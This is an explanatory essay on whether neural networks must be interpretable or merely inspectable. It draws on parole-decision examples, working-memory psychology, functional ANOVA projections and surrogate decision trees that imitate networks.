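# Must a neural network be interpretable, or is it enough that people can inspect its decisions?

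## The argument that inspection matters more than simplicity

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. The question is hardest for neural networks, the large mathematical functions behind chatbots, image recognition and many medical tools. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, list systems that diagnose retinal disease and screen for breast cancer among those already used in clinics. Many people want every such system to be an interpretable model, meaning one restricted in form so that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. Others think this demand is mistaken, because people may be able to find out why a function gave a particular answer even when it is far too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

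### What a network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and gives out another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a scan, or facts about a prisoner who has applied for parole. In between lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed amounts called weights, adds up the results, applies some simple rule and passes the answer on. A unit with two inputs, x and y, might compute

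max(0, 0.8x − 0.5y + 0.1)

which comes to 1.2 when x is 2 and y is 1, and to 0 when x is 1 and y is 2. The numbers inside the formula stay the same for every input. The 1.2 and the 0 are activations: they arise inside the network for one particular input and change with the next.

Researchers don't choose a neural network's weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how they start with random values, let the network make a prediction, and have a separate algorithm adjust the weights so that the right answer becomes slightly more likely. A language model predicts the next word, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

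A very small network is easy to understand. Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) describes a network that classifies points by which of two curves on a plane they lie on. With only an input and an output layer, the network can only draw a straight line between the curves, and no straight line separates these two. Adding a middle layer bends the plane so that a straight line can separate them. When each layer has two or three units, a person can plot every stage and watch this happen. But an ordinary small image of a handwritten digit has 784 numbers, which is too many dimensions to plot.

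A neural network can be opaque even when all its numbers are public. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes step by step how Llama 3.1 405B works, a language model that Meta released with all 405 billion of its weights. The model stores each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of 16,384 numbers; the list for "right" begins −0.00089, 0.01093, 0.00103. A text of 1,000 words becomes some 16 million activations, which pass through 126 layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every possible next word. Soares timed himself reading out the first 32 numbers for "right" and calculated that the full list would take more than seventeen hours. Reciting all the weights would take 5,133 years. Writing out the calculations behind a single word-fragment would take over ten million years,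 and the person doing it still wouldn't understand why that fragment came next.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats a neural network's published code and weights as a complete and faithful explanation of its behaviour, but not as enough to make it interpretable. Even a model with 7 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, contains 28 billion bits, more than anyone could read in a year without sleep. The paper therefore requires an explanation to be short. The argument for inspection starts from the fact that a short explanation can come from a large model.

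### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person could take the input and the weights and work through the whole model's calculations to the same output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has its own meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a single solution even with data nobody has seen yet, but Lipton noted that no one could give such a guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*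 (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, still sorts its candidates by these three categories.

Simple kinds of model are not automatically interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to work through than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a model's apparent clarity depends largely on its labels. A diagram in which season affects rain and sprinklers, and both of these wet the pavement, looks clear until someone replaces the words with random strings, even though the mathematics stays the same. One commenter thought the title too strong,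 because quantity matters as well. Five unlabelled numbers are easier to understand than 5,000, though there is little difference between a trillion and a quadrillion.

Lipton contrasted all three kinds of transparency with post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a trained model's output. For example, a program might justify calling a tumour malignant by showing other tumours that the model treats as similar. People also give post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, since nobody can describe how their own brain works. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, agrees that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning and goes further by questioning whether machine learning has a "black box problem" as important as people suppose.

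Parole decisions illustrate the difference between interpretability, post-hoc explanation and inspectability. A five-item scorecard that a clerk could add up is an interpretable model. A paragraph of reasons that a second program writes after the decision is a post-hoc explanation. Inspectability is the degree to which a person with suitable tools can find out what drove the decision, even if the whole model is too large to understand. An investigator's tools might include post-hoc explanations, but having one does not make a decision inspectable, because the explanation may be wrong.

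Simulatability requires that a person be able to work through the model unaided in reasonable time. Matthew Barnett pointed out in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (2019) that, by this standard, no interpretable model can outperform people. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by trying out many possible continuations, would count as uninterpretable, although programmers understand it well. Barnett therefore distinguished decision simulatability, where a person can step through the procedure and get the same output for any input, from theory simulatability. An algorithm passes the test for theory simulatability if someone can study it for a few hours and then run it without the description, using only a pen and blank paper. A person could run tree search this way, even if the game took years, but nobody could run a large network, because they could not memorize its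 weights in a few hours.

Readers objected that a large decision tree also fails this test, and that anyone who still had the training data could in principle retrain the network on paper. Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones, but answered that understanding how a model came about is different from understanding the model, and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name for the idea. The test allows a person unlimited time and paper but takes away the model. Someone investigating a refusal of parole works under easier conditions, because they still have the network, the prisoner's file and a computer.

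### McCluskey's post on opaque networks

Peter McCluskey made an early case for looking at decisions in this way in February 2017, on the blog Bayesian Investor. He was responding to a Slate Star Codex passage about a future inmate who asks why he was denied parole and hears that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle". McCluskey was unsure whether people who wrote such things believed them or had worded them carelessly. He agreed that networks are opaque in an important sense, but thought "impossible even in principle" was the wrong description. He attributed most of the difficulty to the amount of information a trained network encodes, and the rest to designers who had goals other than making it understandable. He said the tax code and large programs written without thought for maintenance are hard to follow for the same reasons.

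One can generally write out a network's choice, McCluskey continued, as something like

0.79316x + 0.020733(0.85298y + 0.00555x + 0.24759z) + …

with 20 or 1,000 more terms. For a network built from units like the one shown earlier, a sum of this kind can be exact for a single decision. Once it is clear which units came out at zero for this prisoner, everything else is multiplication and addition. The next prisoner may switch on different units and so get different coefficients, which is why the sum suits one decision better than it suits the network. In principle, though often not in practice, one could also trace the coefficients back to the choice of training examples.

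McCluskey thought such a sum should make it fairly easy to show the inmate that all the factors behind the refusal looked somewhat sensible. McCluskey's post rates human judges worse, putting the chance that a refusal was due to the time since the judge's last meal at nearly 50%. A reader doubted that this finding would hold up, and the argument is stronger without it. McCluskey did not infer that the network would be fair. If it predicted more reoffending among orange-haired people than among bald people, the cause could be a skewed choice of training examples or a real pattern in reoffending. Telling these apart takes more knowledge of people than AI had at the time.

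Why, then, do such explanations leave people dissatisfied? McCluskey's answer was that they want several things at once and have not asked whether they can have them:

- a translation into ordinary or philosophical language that loses no information
- no arbitrary-looking numbers
- a fit with human working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines items at one moment
- a separation of what matters in the present context from the complexity that serves more obscure ones
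- a full reflection of the human intentions behind the category or decision

McCluskey thinks some of these wishes are at least as hard to fulfil as building human-level AI. They also conflict, since a sum of a thousand terms cannot keep all its information and still fit into a memory that holds only a handful of items. A more modest wish is to see only the information that the current question requires, and inspection may be able to provide that.

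### The argument in steps

The following reconstruction combines steps from several authors, chiefly McCluskey, Olah, and Erasmus and colleagues, and the whole argument should not be attributed to any one of them.

1. A network of useful size computes a function with far more parts than a person can hold in working memory.
2. That limit restricts what a person can hold at once. It does not restrict what a person can examine piece by piece, with time, paper and instruments.
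3. Some views of the function, and some simpler functions that lie close to it, are small enough to hold and keep most of the detail.
4. So the test for a model should be whether people can inspect its decisions, and not whether the whole of it fits into one head.

Some people phrase this test as whether one can "introspect" a model's decisions. They use the word to mean a person examining the decision from outside, not a model or a person reporting on itself.

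Llama has 405 billion weights, which is enough to show that no one can hold a whole network in mind. Erasmus and colleagues offer a philosophical defence of the next step, which is to ask whether people can examine a model instead. On one standard account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. If one of the laws is replaced with twenty that jointly imply it, the deduction still works, so the explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, describe the model's behaviour in general or in one region, and match exactly or only roughly.

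The argument depends mainly on the claim that small views can keep most of the detail. Olah borrows an analogy from the designer Bret Victor, who points out that people cannot hear ultrasound but can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. But Olah warns that microscopes and telescopes are lucky cases, because what they show resembles what our eyes already handle. Much more often, converting unfamiliar data into something we can sense loses all but its crudest features, like keeping only the average colour of a photograph. Researchers need to measure case by case whether a view keeps enough detail.

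Working memory still matters for inspection, because somebody has to read the result. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by weighting known examples, so anyone can see how much each example counted. This is of little practical use if the weight is spread thinly over thousands of examples. The paper therefore scores inspectability by the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), which is the effective number of examples a person must look at. Weight shared equally among five examples, for instance, scores 5. A model of any size can be inspectable by this measure, provided that each decision rests on only a few examples.

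### Two objections

A simpler view may leave out the detail that matters. From here on, a projection is the member of a simpler family of functions that is closest to the original on a given set of inputs, and the residual is whatever it leaves out. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the residual never vanishes. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and shows that any explanation simpler than that must be wrong somewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is or whom it affects. In one experiment that Barnett discusses, a decision tree agreed with the network it was meant to approximate on about 85–90% of test cases. A reader asked what to do if something goes wrong and the case turns out to be one of the other 10–15%, and Barnett had no good answer to hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid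 the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Potts (2025) reports in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that some sceptics expect faithful explanations to grow with the systems they describe until they are useless to people. Potts replies that biologists are not deterred from studying living things, and that networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a reason to keep looking for short, faithful explanations, but it is hardly evidence that they exist.

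The other objection is that inspection may not help the inspector. Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy people may produce plausible but false explanations, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to disguise racial discrimination. Even a correct explanation can leave out what a person needs to judge a decision. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who inspected a decision would correctly see that asthma had lowered the score, but would need to know about the treatment to understand why nobody should use that score to decide who gets care first.

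## What working memory limits and what it does not

In the argument for inspection, working memory limits what people can hold in mind at once, not what they can work through in turn. Psychologists have measured this limit for decades and still disagree about its size, but their experiments give a fairly good idea of what it restricts.

### Seven items or four

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compares two kinds of experiment that happened to produce similar numbers. In the first kind, people identified a single sensation. Listeners who had learned a number for each tone never confused the tones when there were only two or three, but often made mistakes when there were five or more. At best they could sort tones into about six classes. The second kind tested immediate memory. People heard a list read at one item per second and repeated it, managing about nine binary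 digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable English words.

A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so people who remember five words hold far more information than people who remember nine binary digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a certain number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much each one contains. He suspected that the repeated appearance of the number seven in studies like these was a coincidence. The psychologist Sidney Smith used chunking to remember more binary digits by learning to rename groups of them. If every group of three has its own name from 0 to 7, the sequence 101000100111001110 becomes 504716. After much practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake. Twenty volunteers who studied such schemes for five or ten minutes also improved,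 but by less than Smith and Miller had expected. Renaming has to be almost automatic, or people lose the next group while they are still translating the last one.

Nelson Cowan reviewed the later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and estimated that people can hold about four chunks in working memory, with group averages of three to five. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to anything else in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Expert chess players have larger chunks than other players but don't hold more of them.

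To find the limit, Cowan relied on experiments that stopped people from forming larger chunks. Some presented too much at once, and others made people keep repeating a single word so that they couldn't rehearse the list. Cowan excluded experiments that left the material in view while people answered, because people could then empty their memory and refill it. An investigator with a printout can do the same. Four chunks is therefore an estimate of how much a person can combine between glances at the page, and it doesn't limit how long the page can be.

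Researchers still dispute how many items working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to temporary links between items. People asked to recall a particular word from a list made more errors as the list grew, but their errors were nearly always other words from the same list. Similarly, a prisoner who reads twenty reasons for being refused parole might remember most of them but mix up which ones counted in his favour.

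### Variables that have to be combined

Understanding a model usually requires grasping how its variables interact, as well as remembering a list of them. Suppose earlier arrests raise a prisoner's predicted risk more if he is young. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. If it holds only for people convicted of theft, the interaction is three-way, and a correct description must include all three variables.

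Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can follow. They gave 30 academics bar graphs showing interactions between two to five invented variables and asked them to complete sentences to match the graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. With five variables, the academics did no better than chance. One comment on the four-way problems, reported in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar material to prevent people from treating several items as one, as a baker does with the step of creaming butter, sugar and egg (*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?*, 2005).

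This finding is a bigger problem than Miller's or Cowan's for the argument that inspection is enough. The academics could look at the graphs and were used to reading such data, but they still failed once they had to consider five variables together. Halford also warned that overloaded workers may make the wrong decision because they switch to a simpler version of the task and don't take everything into account, and an inspector could do the same.

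People can get around the limit in two ways, which *Planning Following Stroke* calls segmentation and chunking. Segmentation means splitting a task into smaller steps and doing them one after another. Chunking means recoding several variables as one, as a speedometer does with distance and time. But chunking hides information, because the position of the needle doesn't show a driver how speed depends on distance or time. Similarly, a bank that combines income, savings and debts into one score for "financial stability" makes its model easier to read, but a customer can no longer see what a smaller debt would have changed.

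### From memory span to sparse models

Machine learning researchers have used the memory limit as a reason to keep models small. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that sparsity (using few terms) is often a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, because people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. Rudin cites two papers for this figure, Miller's and Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), though Cowan's puts the limit at three to five.

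A training method can build in sparsity by looking for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

The memory limit justifies keeping a model small when its terms interact. Rudin wants people to see how variables work jointly, and Halford's evidence suggests that even seven would be too many if all of them interacted. But many models don't require people to consider the variables jointly. A clerk can add up a twenty-row scorecard one row at a time, keeping a running total. The psychological evidence therefore supports limiting how many variables interact, which is different from limiting the size of the whole model. Rudin doesn't treat sparsity as a general rule either,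 since it makes no sense for the pixels of an image, and a large logical model can still give a small explanation for each case.

A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before every answer has 1,024 possible end points, but each prisoner's case passes through only ten questions. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might come in two types, one depending on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A tree can be harder to follow as a whole than a small neural network and still be easy to follow for one prisoner.

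### What slows people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity make a model hard to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had learned them by studying aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Half of the experiments concerned the aliens' favourite foods and half their medical treatment. A typical rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables and grains.

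Participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. The rules stayed on the screen throughout. Separate experiments varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts the rules built from simpler conditions, and how often the relevant conditions appeared. The times below are averages for correct answers.

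| Added complexity | Range tested | Extra seconds (medicine) | Extra seconds (food) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line of rules | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

People thus took over 20 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one, and eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. The effect of new concepts was clear in both settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. After correction for the number of tests, length had a significant effect in only one setting. According to the paper's text, this was the food setting, but according to the p-values in its table, it was the medical one.

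None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and Lage and colleagues think this pushed any effect into the response times. That fits the idea that people with the rules in front of them can make up for limited working memory by taking longer. But the longest set had only ten lines, so the experiments can't show whether the same holds for a thousand. The participants were also a selected group, since the researchers kept only 367 of 900 recruits after removing those who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long. Earlier research that Lage and colleagues review is mixed. One study found longer models harder to simulate accurately, while others found that larger models can be easier to understand.

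Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when each rule spelled it out. This surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help by letting people remember one thing in place of several. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, suggests that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Lack of practice may also have mattered, as it did for Smith's volunteers, because each named concept was new and appeared only twice. A doctor who has used the word "sepsis" for twenty years doesn't need to look it up. Named concepts that help an expert may therefore slow down a defendant or a patient who reads the same explanation once.

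The question about a changed fact was the hardest. In five of the six experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer it than to predict the system's answer, and they got it right significantly less often. It is also the question an investigator most needs to answer, because checking for discrimination means asking whether someone of a different race or sex would have had the same result.

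### Labels as chunks

Names can also make a model look clearer than it is. John Wentworth points out in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the diagram of seasons, rain and sprinklers could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. He thinks interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A researcher who finds a part labelled "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, which is no easier than checking an unlabelled unit in a neural network. He thinks it may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their lack of labels makes people's ignorance obvious.

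Miller noticed that people tend to remember an event by describing it and later reconstruct the details from the description. He therefore thought that errors in eyewitness testimony follow from the words the witness chose. A wrong label on part of a model could mislead an inspector in the same way.

The commenter who thought quantity also matters accepted the point about labels, but would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems *can* be giant inscrutable messes too. Today's causal models usually have a few parts that people chose and named, but a causal model large enough to match human abilities might have billions of parts that a computer inferred from data.

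### Understanding a laptop part by part

Around 2020, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, discussed online whether anyone could understand a large neural network. One of them wanted developers to understand the mechanism inside a network before releasing it. A critic replied that someone with years of training in computer science could not understand even a laptop this way, although laptops, unlike neural networks, are designed to be understandable and have textbooks written about them.

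The first researcher answered that no single person has to understand every part. Almost certainly no one can explain how a laptop loads a website down to its individual logic gates. But the company that makes the laptop has people who understand each subsystem and others who know how the subsystems fit together, and between them they can find and repair faults. Another participant added that nobody holds an entire complex system in mind at once, and that this is no reason to stop studying its mechanisms.

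The critic then dropped the laptop example but restated the objection. Engineers developed laptops gradually, understanding each component before they built on it, while a trained network is more like a laptop that fell out of the sky. Developers could train small networks, study them and assemble larger ones from them, but the critic expected them to fall behind competitors who trained everything at once. By the critic's rough estimate, researchers had spent about $2.5 million worth of time understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. Later efforts should cost less, since researchers had learned what to look for, but the critic still expected the work to grow faster than the network unless the network's parts were easy to separate.

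People can study a system part by part only if the parts interact weakly enough that each can be understood without keeping all the others in mind. This depends on how much information one part has to pass on to the next. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of five switches are up. Flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off depending on the other four, which makes this a five-way interaction. Yet anyone can predict the lamp by going through the switches in order and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. If each step depended on the exact position of every earlier switch, a person would have to remember all of those positions.

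Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will divide up so conveniently, since a unit may take inputs from every unit in the previous layer. A single decision is easier to take apart. McCluskey's sum for one prisoner contains no interactions, so an investigator can check its terms one at a time, starting with the largest. The interactions return when the investigator asks whether the prisoner would have got parole if he had been five years older, because a different age may switch on different units. The investigator can change the age in the file and run the network again instead of working out the answer mentally.

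## Approximating a whole network with a simpler model

McCluskey's sum explains one prisoner's refusal, but another prisoner's may need a different sum. Understanding how a network treats prisoners in general requires one simpler function that approximates the network for all of them. Researchers have built such functions since the 1990s, mostly as decision trees, sets of rules or sums of curves. All of them leave out part of what the network does, and how much this matters depends on whether the missing part changes anyone's decision.

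### The closest simple function

To find a projection, one needs the network's function f, a family G of simpler functions (for instance, all sums of single-variable effects) and a distribution that gives the chance of each input X. The projection is the member g of G that makes

E[(f(X) − g(X))²]

as small as possible, where E means the average over inputs from that distribution. The residual is f − g. The share of variance that the projection keeps is

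R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X))

where Var(f(X)) measures how much the output of f varies from one input to another. An R² of 1 means that g matches f on every input that can occur, and 0 means that g does no better than always giving the average of f.

Take a function of three inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance:

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5x₂x₃

Suppose the model recommends parole whenever f is positive. The last term of f is an interaction. On average x₃ has no effect of its own, but it changes the weight of x₂, which is 3.5 when x₃ is +1 and 0.5 when x₃ is −1. The closest sum of single-variable effects is 3x₁ + 2x₂. Each term of f contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance, so f has a variance of 9 + 4 + 2.25 = 15.25. The sum of single-variable effects accounts for 13 of this, or 85%.

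| x₁ | x₂ | f when x₃ = +1 | f when x₃ = −1 | 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 3x₁ + 0.65x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.65 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.35 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −2.35 |
| −1 | −1 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −5 | −3.65 |

Despite its R² of 85%, the projection gets two of the eight decisions wrong, those where x₃ is +1 and the other two inputs differ. It also omits x₃, so a reader would conclude that x₃ is irrelevant, although changing x₃ alone reverses the decision in half of the cases. If G also includes pairwise interactions, the projection is f itself.

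Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") does this splitting for any function with a finite variance:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

f₀ is the average output, fᵢ is how much the average changes once we know xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is what knowing both variables adds to their separate effects. Later terms involve three or more variables. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) explains that when the inputs are independent, the decomposition is unique and each component is a projection. The variances of the components then add up to the variance of f. These contributions are usually called Sobol indices (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). In the example, x₁ accounts for 59% of the variance, x₂ for 26% and the interaction for 15%.

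The complete decomposition of a function of 20 inputs has over a million components, so it is no easier to read than the network. The simplification comes from keeping only a few components, which *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes as the difference between additive models and the full decomposition.

### The same function with different inputs

Now let x₃ be −1 in 95% of the training cases. Its average is −0.9, so the interaction 1.5x₂x₃ behaves on average like −1.35x₂, and the closest sum of single-variable effects becomes 3x₁ + 0.65x₂. This projection keeps about 96% of the variance and gets 2.5% of decisions wrong. It looks much better than the earlier one, although f is the same.

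Suppose the parole board then uses the model in a region where x₃ is always +1. The projection now gets 50% of decisions wrong. In this region f equals 3x₁ + 3.5x₂, so the decision always follows x₂, while the projection always follows x₁. Even R² falls only to 62%, which would be a weak warning.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) observed a similar failure in small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained networks on strings of nested brackets to close each bracket with one of the right type. They then simplified the part of the network that finds the matching bracket by cutting the lists of numbers it compares down to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original still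 got almost everything right, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from it. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Someone who studied only the simplified versions could therefore have underestimated or overestimated how well the original would handle unfamiliar strings.

The choice of data distribution affects how a model is described, even when its predictions stay the same. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that one function can have several descriptions that seem to contradict each other. Suppose a model adds two points to a prisoner's risk if he is both young and previously arrested. One can rewrite this as two points for being young, two for an earlier arrest, and minus two for anyone with at least one of these. Each prisoner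 gets the same score from both versions, but the second seems to raise the score for youth alone. Functional ANOVA gives a single description by assigning as much of the variance as possible to single variables and only the remainder to interactions. This split depends on how common each combination is, so Lengerich and colleagues argue that people can only understand effects together with a data distribution.

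Correlated inputs also make it hard to tell which input a network uses. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of two inputs that always have the same value. A decomposition can credit the whole effect to either input without changing any prediction. If all the prisoners with an earlier arrest, and no others, came from one district, a simpler model could agree with the network on every prisoner without showing which of the two facts the network used.

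### How much trained models lose

Ferrere and colleagues also measured how well single-variable effects can reproduce a trained model's output. For a mushroom classifier, they reproduced practically all of it (R² ≈ 1), with smell among the most important features. R² was 0.54 for a network that estimates the probability that a black-and-white image shows a handwritten 3, 0.45 for a model of the board game Connect 4, and 0.36 for a deep network trained on results of the video game Dota 2. It was 0.003 for a model that classifies poker hands, which makes sense because a single card reveals almost nothing about whether a hand contains a pair.

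Adding interactions makes the approximation more accurate, but the description soon becomes very long. In the handwriting example, Ferrere and colleagues built the single-pixel effects from 674 elementary functions. With 2,500 functions, including interactions between neighbouring pixels, R² rose to 0.77, and with 10,000 it reached 0.86. Nobody could understand the network by reading 10,000 functions, although a program could use them to show which pixels counted in one image. A small view made of single-variable effects therefore keeps most of the detail of the mushroom model, but not of the poker model.

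*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) presents a method that extracts a curve for each input from a trained network. It relies on the network's final layer only adding up weighted activations. For each input, the method runs the network with that input active and all others at zero or another baseline, then with all the others active and that input at its baseline, recording the activations just before the final layer each time. It then splits the predictions so that any part the other inputs could account for does not also count towards that input. Whatever no single input accounts for goes into an explicit interaction residual. On an artificial problem with known curves, the method scored 0.989 for recovering them, against 0.966 for a version of SHAP, which assigns each input a share of a single prediction. However, a person with an age but no other characteristics is unlike anyone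 in a real dataset, so curves from such inputs may partly describe how the network responds to cases it will never be given.

### Trees and rules that copy a network

A surrogate does not have to be a sum. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented a program called TREPAN that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Ordinary tree-building runs short of data, because each question divides the training cases further and leaves few to choose the next question with. TREPAN gets round this by inventing more cases that fit the answers so far and running them through the network. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It always extends the tree at the point with the highest value of

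(share of cases that reach this point) × (1 − fidelity at this point)

so that new questions go where they can remove the most disagreement. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", and Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions in total. The invented cases have a weakness, because TREPAN draws each feature largely separately and may combine values that never occur together.

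In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a different kind of tree for images. Each branching point multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of going right. Each end point holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the correct answers and the network's predictions. The predictions contain more information than the correct answers because they show, for example, that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8.

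The first four rows below come from Craven and Shavlik and the last two from Frosst and Hinton, who did not report agreement. All figures except agreement are accuracies on test cases. The results for letters use an ensemble of several networks instead of a single network.

| Task | Network | Tree trained on data alone | Tree trained with the network | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
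| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | – |
| Letters | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | – |

In every row, the tree that learned from the network is more accurate than the tree that learned from data alone, but less accurate than the network. On handwritten digits, the better tree makes about four times as many mistakes as the network. The promoter result shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. That tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, so it must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong. This is useful if the tree will make the decisions, but not if an investigator is using the tree to find out why the network made those mistakes.

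Frosst and Hinton avoid this problem by using the tree in place of the network, so their explanations are exact, though not always short. In the digit tree, a case passes through eight branching points, each with a weight for every one of the 784 pixels. A person can view these weights as eight pictures, and some of those near the end of a path are easy to read. One branching point there checks for strokes in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all the end points would have made the tree slightly more accurate, but every explanation would then have involved the whole tree.

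Decision trees often have to grow deep before they imitate a complex model well. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, therefore turn tree paths into separate if-then rules. The user chooses which rules to keep by setting how closely a rule must match the model, how many cases it must cover and how many conditions it may have. Requiring short rules that closely match the model can leave some cases without any rule. Such a gap is easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because the user can see that the surrogate doesn't cover the case.

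Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that "surrogate" has a different meaning in engineering. Engineers use the word for a fast approximation of a slow simulation, and the approximation may be as opaque as any neural network.

### Training a network to suit its tree

Instead of looking for a tree that fits a finished network, one can train the network so that a small tree will fit it. The decision tree that Barnett discussed came from an experiment of this kind. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, chose the network's weights W to minimise

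(prediction errors) + λ × Ω(W)

where Ω(W) is the average number of yes-or-no questions that a decision tree needs to imitate the network. A higher λ favours networks with smaller trees. Training adjusts weights by small steps, and a tree doesn't change smoothly when a weight does, so Wu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate Ω from the weights of the first. Barnett considered the extra cost a crucial flaw, since the paper reports almost double the training time. But that figure applies only to rounds in which the second network has to learn. Wu and colleagues updated it once every 25 rounds, which made training on their speech data only about 4% slower on average.

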